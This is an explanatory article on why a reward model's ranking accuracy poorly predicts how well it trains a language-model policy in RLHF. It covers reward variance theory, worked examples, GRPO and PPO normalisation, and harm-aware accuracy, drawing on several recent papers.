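A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair it scores higher. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 therefore count the same as scores of 1 and 2, but the size of the gap also affects what the policy learns. Developers also usually measure accuracy on a fixed collection of responses, which may be unlike anything the policy writes. Both limitations may have contributed when top-scoring reward models produced poor results in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, and when accurate reasoning judges did so in Raychev and colleagues' work on stories.

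### A worked example

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Policy's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score from reward model 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score from reward model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The policy's average true reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37. Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 ranks B above C, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong.

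With β = 0.5, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives new probabilities of 0.175, 0.648 and 0.177 for reward model 2, raising the average true reward to 0.760. For reward model 1, the probabilities become 0.594, 0.303 and 0.103, and the average rises only to 0.376. Even training on the true reward gives slightly less than reward model 2, at 0.752, because the true rewards are less spread out than reward model 2's scores, so the policy moves less.

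The misranked pair matters if optimisation goes on for long enough. As β approaches zero, reward model 1 trains the policy to always give C, which has a true reward of 1, while reward model 2 trains it to always give B, which has a true reward of 0.9.

### Reward variance and training speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures the spread of scores by the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

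Var = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. In the example it is 0.000045 for reward model 1 and 0.229 for reward model 2. Responses that the policy rarely gives hardly affect the average, so the same reward model can have a high reward variance with one policy and a low one with another.

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. A gradient step changes a response's logit in proportion to

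π(y | x) · ( r(x, y) − average score )

If all the probable responses score close to the average, the second factor is tiny for each of them. An improbable response may score far above the average, but its first factor is tiny. In the example, the true reward initially rises 84 times as fast with reward model 2 as with reward model 1.

The paper's main theorem extends this to ordinary language models. Let V be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time t that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount satisfies

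t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

The bound applies to the time needed to raise either the reward model's score or the true reward. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Earlier work had shown that the gradient goes to zero as the reward variance does. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't quickly grow back, because the higher derivatives go to zero too.

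The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. C also shrinks with the square of the response length, so the bound is too loose to predict how long a real run will take. Although low reward variance guarantees slow training, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, proves that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and therefore favours high-variance prompts in training. But this improvement is in the reward used for training, which may not be the true reward.

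*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also proves that, for any starting policy with one logit per response, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model ranks a single very good response first and gets every other pair wrong, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is at most 0.2%. These are extreme cases, but the paper stresses that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

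The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose responses P and Q are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to P and another only to Q. A policy that often produces P and almost never Q improves quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces Q and almost never P.

Neither problem affects best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. There, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

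### Testing the link in practice

The paper tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. It trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM labelled, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt correct. The paper put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

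| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

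Training on the shrunken gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated negatively with that rise, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

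These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the five trained reward models have the same order on reward variance as on accuracy with the policy's responses. Only the artificially shrunken reward separates the two. In four further versions of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between reward variance and the gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance correlated much more strongly with the rise in the reward model's own score, at 0.66 to 0.98 over all five versions.

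The advantage of the less accurate reward models was also limited to short training runs. With longer training, the gold reward of the policies trained with them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models had usually moved less far from their starting point at any given level of gold reward.

### Different policies, different reward models

The paper then trained six policies with four public reward models. The table shows the rise in gold reward, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in its heading.

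| Policy | GRM, Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM, Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 2, 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

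The best reward model changes with the policy, as the theory predicts. But the one with the highest RewardBench score was still the best for four of the six policies, although the differences in the last row are no larger than the variation between runs.

RM-Gemma-2B shows why high reward variance isn't enough. With every policy, it had the highest variance and its own score rose the most in training. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and the gold reward rose less than with most of the other reward models.

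### Would rescaling the scores solve the problem?

In the worked example, the more accurate reward model 1 trains a worse policy only because its scores are on a smaller scale. Multiplying them by 71 gives them the same standard deviation as reward model 2's. The best policy then has an average true reward of 0.798, compared with 0.760 for reward model 2. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.007 would have the same effect, so a developer who tuned β separately for each reward model would remove the disadvantage.

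Real reward models are harder to fix because the spread of their scores differs from prompt to prompt. No single multiplier can fix the shrunken gold reward, whose scores are a thousand times too close together on half of the prompts and normal on the rest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also reports that scaling up the rewards did not change the results in preliminary tests. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that when the true gradient is tiny, the noise from sampling only a few responses can be much larger than the gradient, and a larger multiplier increases the noise too.

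However, the paper's normalisation may exaggerate the differences in reward variance. The paper divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, which makes the total variance 1. A reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt and 37% is between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the offsets between prompts, so a reward model could have a low reward variance just because its offsets are large.

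One of the versions with a 1-billion-parameter policy instead divided each reward model's rewards by the square root of their average variance. This gives every reward model the same V, so the theorem no longer predicts any difference between them. The correlation between the original reward variance and the gold reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28. With only six reward models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

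### What PPO and GRPO normalise

PPO's value function and GRPO's group average correct for reward offsets between prompts by subtracting a baseline. This subtraction leaves the exact gradient unchanged, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) explains, so it can't compensate for a small reward gap between two responses. Developers using PPO also often divide all rewards by one running standard deviation, which corrects the overall scale but not the differences in spread between prompts.

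GRPO's division within each group also removes the scale of the scores, so scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 1 and 2. Raychev and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained their reasoning judges. They doubled the reward for a correct verdict if the judge's majority verdict was right with the two stories in either order. The bonus applied to every correct verdict in a group, so GRPO's division cancelled it almost exactly, and it had no real effect on training.

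This division can correct for compressed scores when the reward model ranks responses well. But it enlarges small gaps whether or not they are meaningful. If eight poems are equally good and their scores differ by 0.001 through noise alone, GRPO turns that noise into full-sized updates. The division also can't help when the sampled group contains no good responses. If the policy writes a good response once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight contains one only about 0.08% of the time.

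When GRPO samples only two responses per prompt, normalizing their rewards always gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so only the order of their scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used two responses per prompt in its GRPO runs, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy improved most with the reward model that had the lowest reward variance of the four.

Another option is to discard the scores and keep only the ranks. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains policies with GRPO on the reward

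1 − (rank − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of responses. Four responses get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however close together they are in quality. This guarantees a spread on every prompt, but it exaggerates trivial differences just as GRPO's division does.

Normalisation that suits policy training can also make a reward model worse for other uses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied reward models that select training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. For all six open reward models and both closed judges they tested, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score did not change the rankings within prompts but made the selected responses less helpful. In one set of experiments, the reward model that most accurately ranked responses to the same prompt selected worse data than another whose average score for each prompt matched the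 human ratings.

### Errors that help or do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on policy training, and find that some are harmless and a few are useful.

An error in a response's score is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average. Training makes such a response less likely anyway, so the size of the error matters little. The error does matter if the response is one of the best available. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives is also harmless, because the response's low probability keeps its effect on the gradient small.

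The reward model errors that help training are those that give a mediocre response a low score. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0. Each response's logit initially changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.05 for the best response and 0.4 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast at first. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the policy stayed on the mediocre response for a long time. When they changed that response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best response. They prove that the delay in reaching the best response can be arbitrarily long if that response is rare enough at the start.

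The same mechanism makes some scoring errors more harmful than they appear. If a bad response is common and scores above average, the policy can stall on it as it would on a mediocre one, even if other responses score higher.

These proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. But the researchers saw similar stalling when they trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. If the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving it half the reward for following only one could lead it to learn only the easier instruction. Rewarding it only for following both could teach it both, although with the hardest pairs this worked in only about half of the runs.

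### How well does accuracy predict the policy?

Researchers had begun to question accuracy as a measure of reward models before this theory appeared. In 2024, teams led by Hamish Ivison, Yanjun Chen and Xueru Wen each reported that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better policies, which Chen's team called the accuracy paradox. In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed judging tests of reward models by how well they predict overoptimisation. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that researchers have blamed the weak link between accuracy and policy quality on reward models that generalise badly or rely on superficial cues.

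In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for better predictors of policy quality after RLHF. They calculated 12 metrics in 12 domains, using pairs of answers that people had ranked and pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct. They then ran RLHF with real reward models and had people compare the resulting policies on a crowdsourcing platform. Human votes make this a stronger test than using another reward model as the judge, as many studies do.

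Shang and colleagues tested whether a better way of counting errors would help. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the average of the policy's responses to that prompt. For example, if the chosen response scores 1.1, the rejected one 1.5 and the policy's average is 2.0, only ordinary accuracy counts an error.

The table compares three measures across their 13 reward models and four policies. Each cell gives the measure's rank correlation with the policy's rise in gold reward, calculated from their published results. The figure in brackets is the share of the largest possible rise that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

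| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on the policy's training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.2 (28%) | 0.1 (26%) | 0.3 (0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4 (24%) | −0.1 (18%) | 0.4 (0%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.9 (25%) | −0.2 (16%) | −0.2 (22%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 (6%) | 0.3 (3%) | 0.3 (3%) |

The reward model ranked highest by harm-aware accuracy was the best one for both Llama policies, but none of the measures is reliable. Differences in overall reward scale can't explain the results, because Shang and colleagues normalised the rewards in every training batch.

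The InternLM reward model is the clearest case of accuracy failing to predict a bad policy. It correctly ranked 82.8% of the pairs from the policies' training prompts, more than seven of the other 12 reward models. It produced the best OLMo policy, but the Llama 1B policy trained with it won only 0.9% of comparisons with the original model, according to a GPT-4 judge. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the accuracy figure was the same for both policies and could not reflect what either would write.

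For the Llama 3B policy, RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest published RewardBench 2 score in the group, 30.6, but the same judge preferred the policy trained with it to the original policy in 76.9% of comparisons. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model, at 84.1, won 67.7% of its comparisons with the original. Each win rate comes from one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

In *RLAR* (2026), a language-model agent chooses a reward model for each prompt. It reads the prompt, the candidate responses and descriptions of the available reward models, then picks the one most likely to rank the responses correctly. On RewardBench 2, this was more accurate than averaging the scores of many reward models, and averaging became much less accurate when the pool grew to 50. But this result doesn't show that the chosen reward models would suit a particular policy.

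### What to measure before a full training run

A developer can run many useful checks with only a sample of responses from the starting policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 training prompts. Shang and colleagues' training runs each generated about 78,000 responses, so a sample of this size takes about 6% as much generation and no training. The developer can reuse the same sample for every candidate reward model.

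Scoring the sample shows how far each reward model separates the policy's own responses. The developer should put the reward models on a common scale, compare the spread of scores within each prompt, and look for prompts where the scores barely differ. An average across prompts can hide these, as the shrunken gold reward shows. With GRPO, the spread matters less than whether small gaps reflect real differences in quality.

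People or a stronger judge can then label pairs from the sample to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. Small differences take many labels to detect. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 2 points. That is precise enough to separate the best and worst of the five trained Pythia reward models, which were 7.3 points apart, but not the top two, which were 0.4 points apart. Harm-aware accuracy needs only the policy's average score for each prompt, which the sample already provides. Looking at a reward model's worst results as well as its average also helps, since *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites evidence that pessimistic measures predict the policy better.

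Best-of-N tests how the reward model behaves under selection for high scores. The developer increases N and checks with an independent judge whether quality keeps rising. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the reward models that did best on this test with 500 held-out prompts also gave strong and stable results in PPO, but in Malik and colleagues' experiments the best-of-N and PPO rankings disagreed. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the starting policy, so it can't reveal errors on responses that appear after much more training.

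A short policy run can reveal more problems, including the effects of the training algorithm and its normalisation. The developer should judge the run with something other than the reward model, because RM-Gemma-2B's own score rose fastest with every policy. Even then, a short run favours reward models that train the policy quickly. In the Pythia experiment, stopping after one or two epochs would have placed an imperfect reward model above the gold reward.
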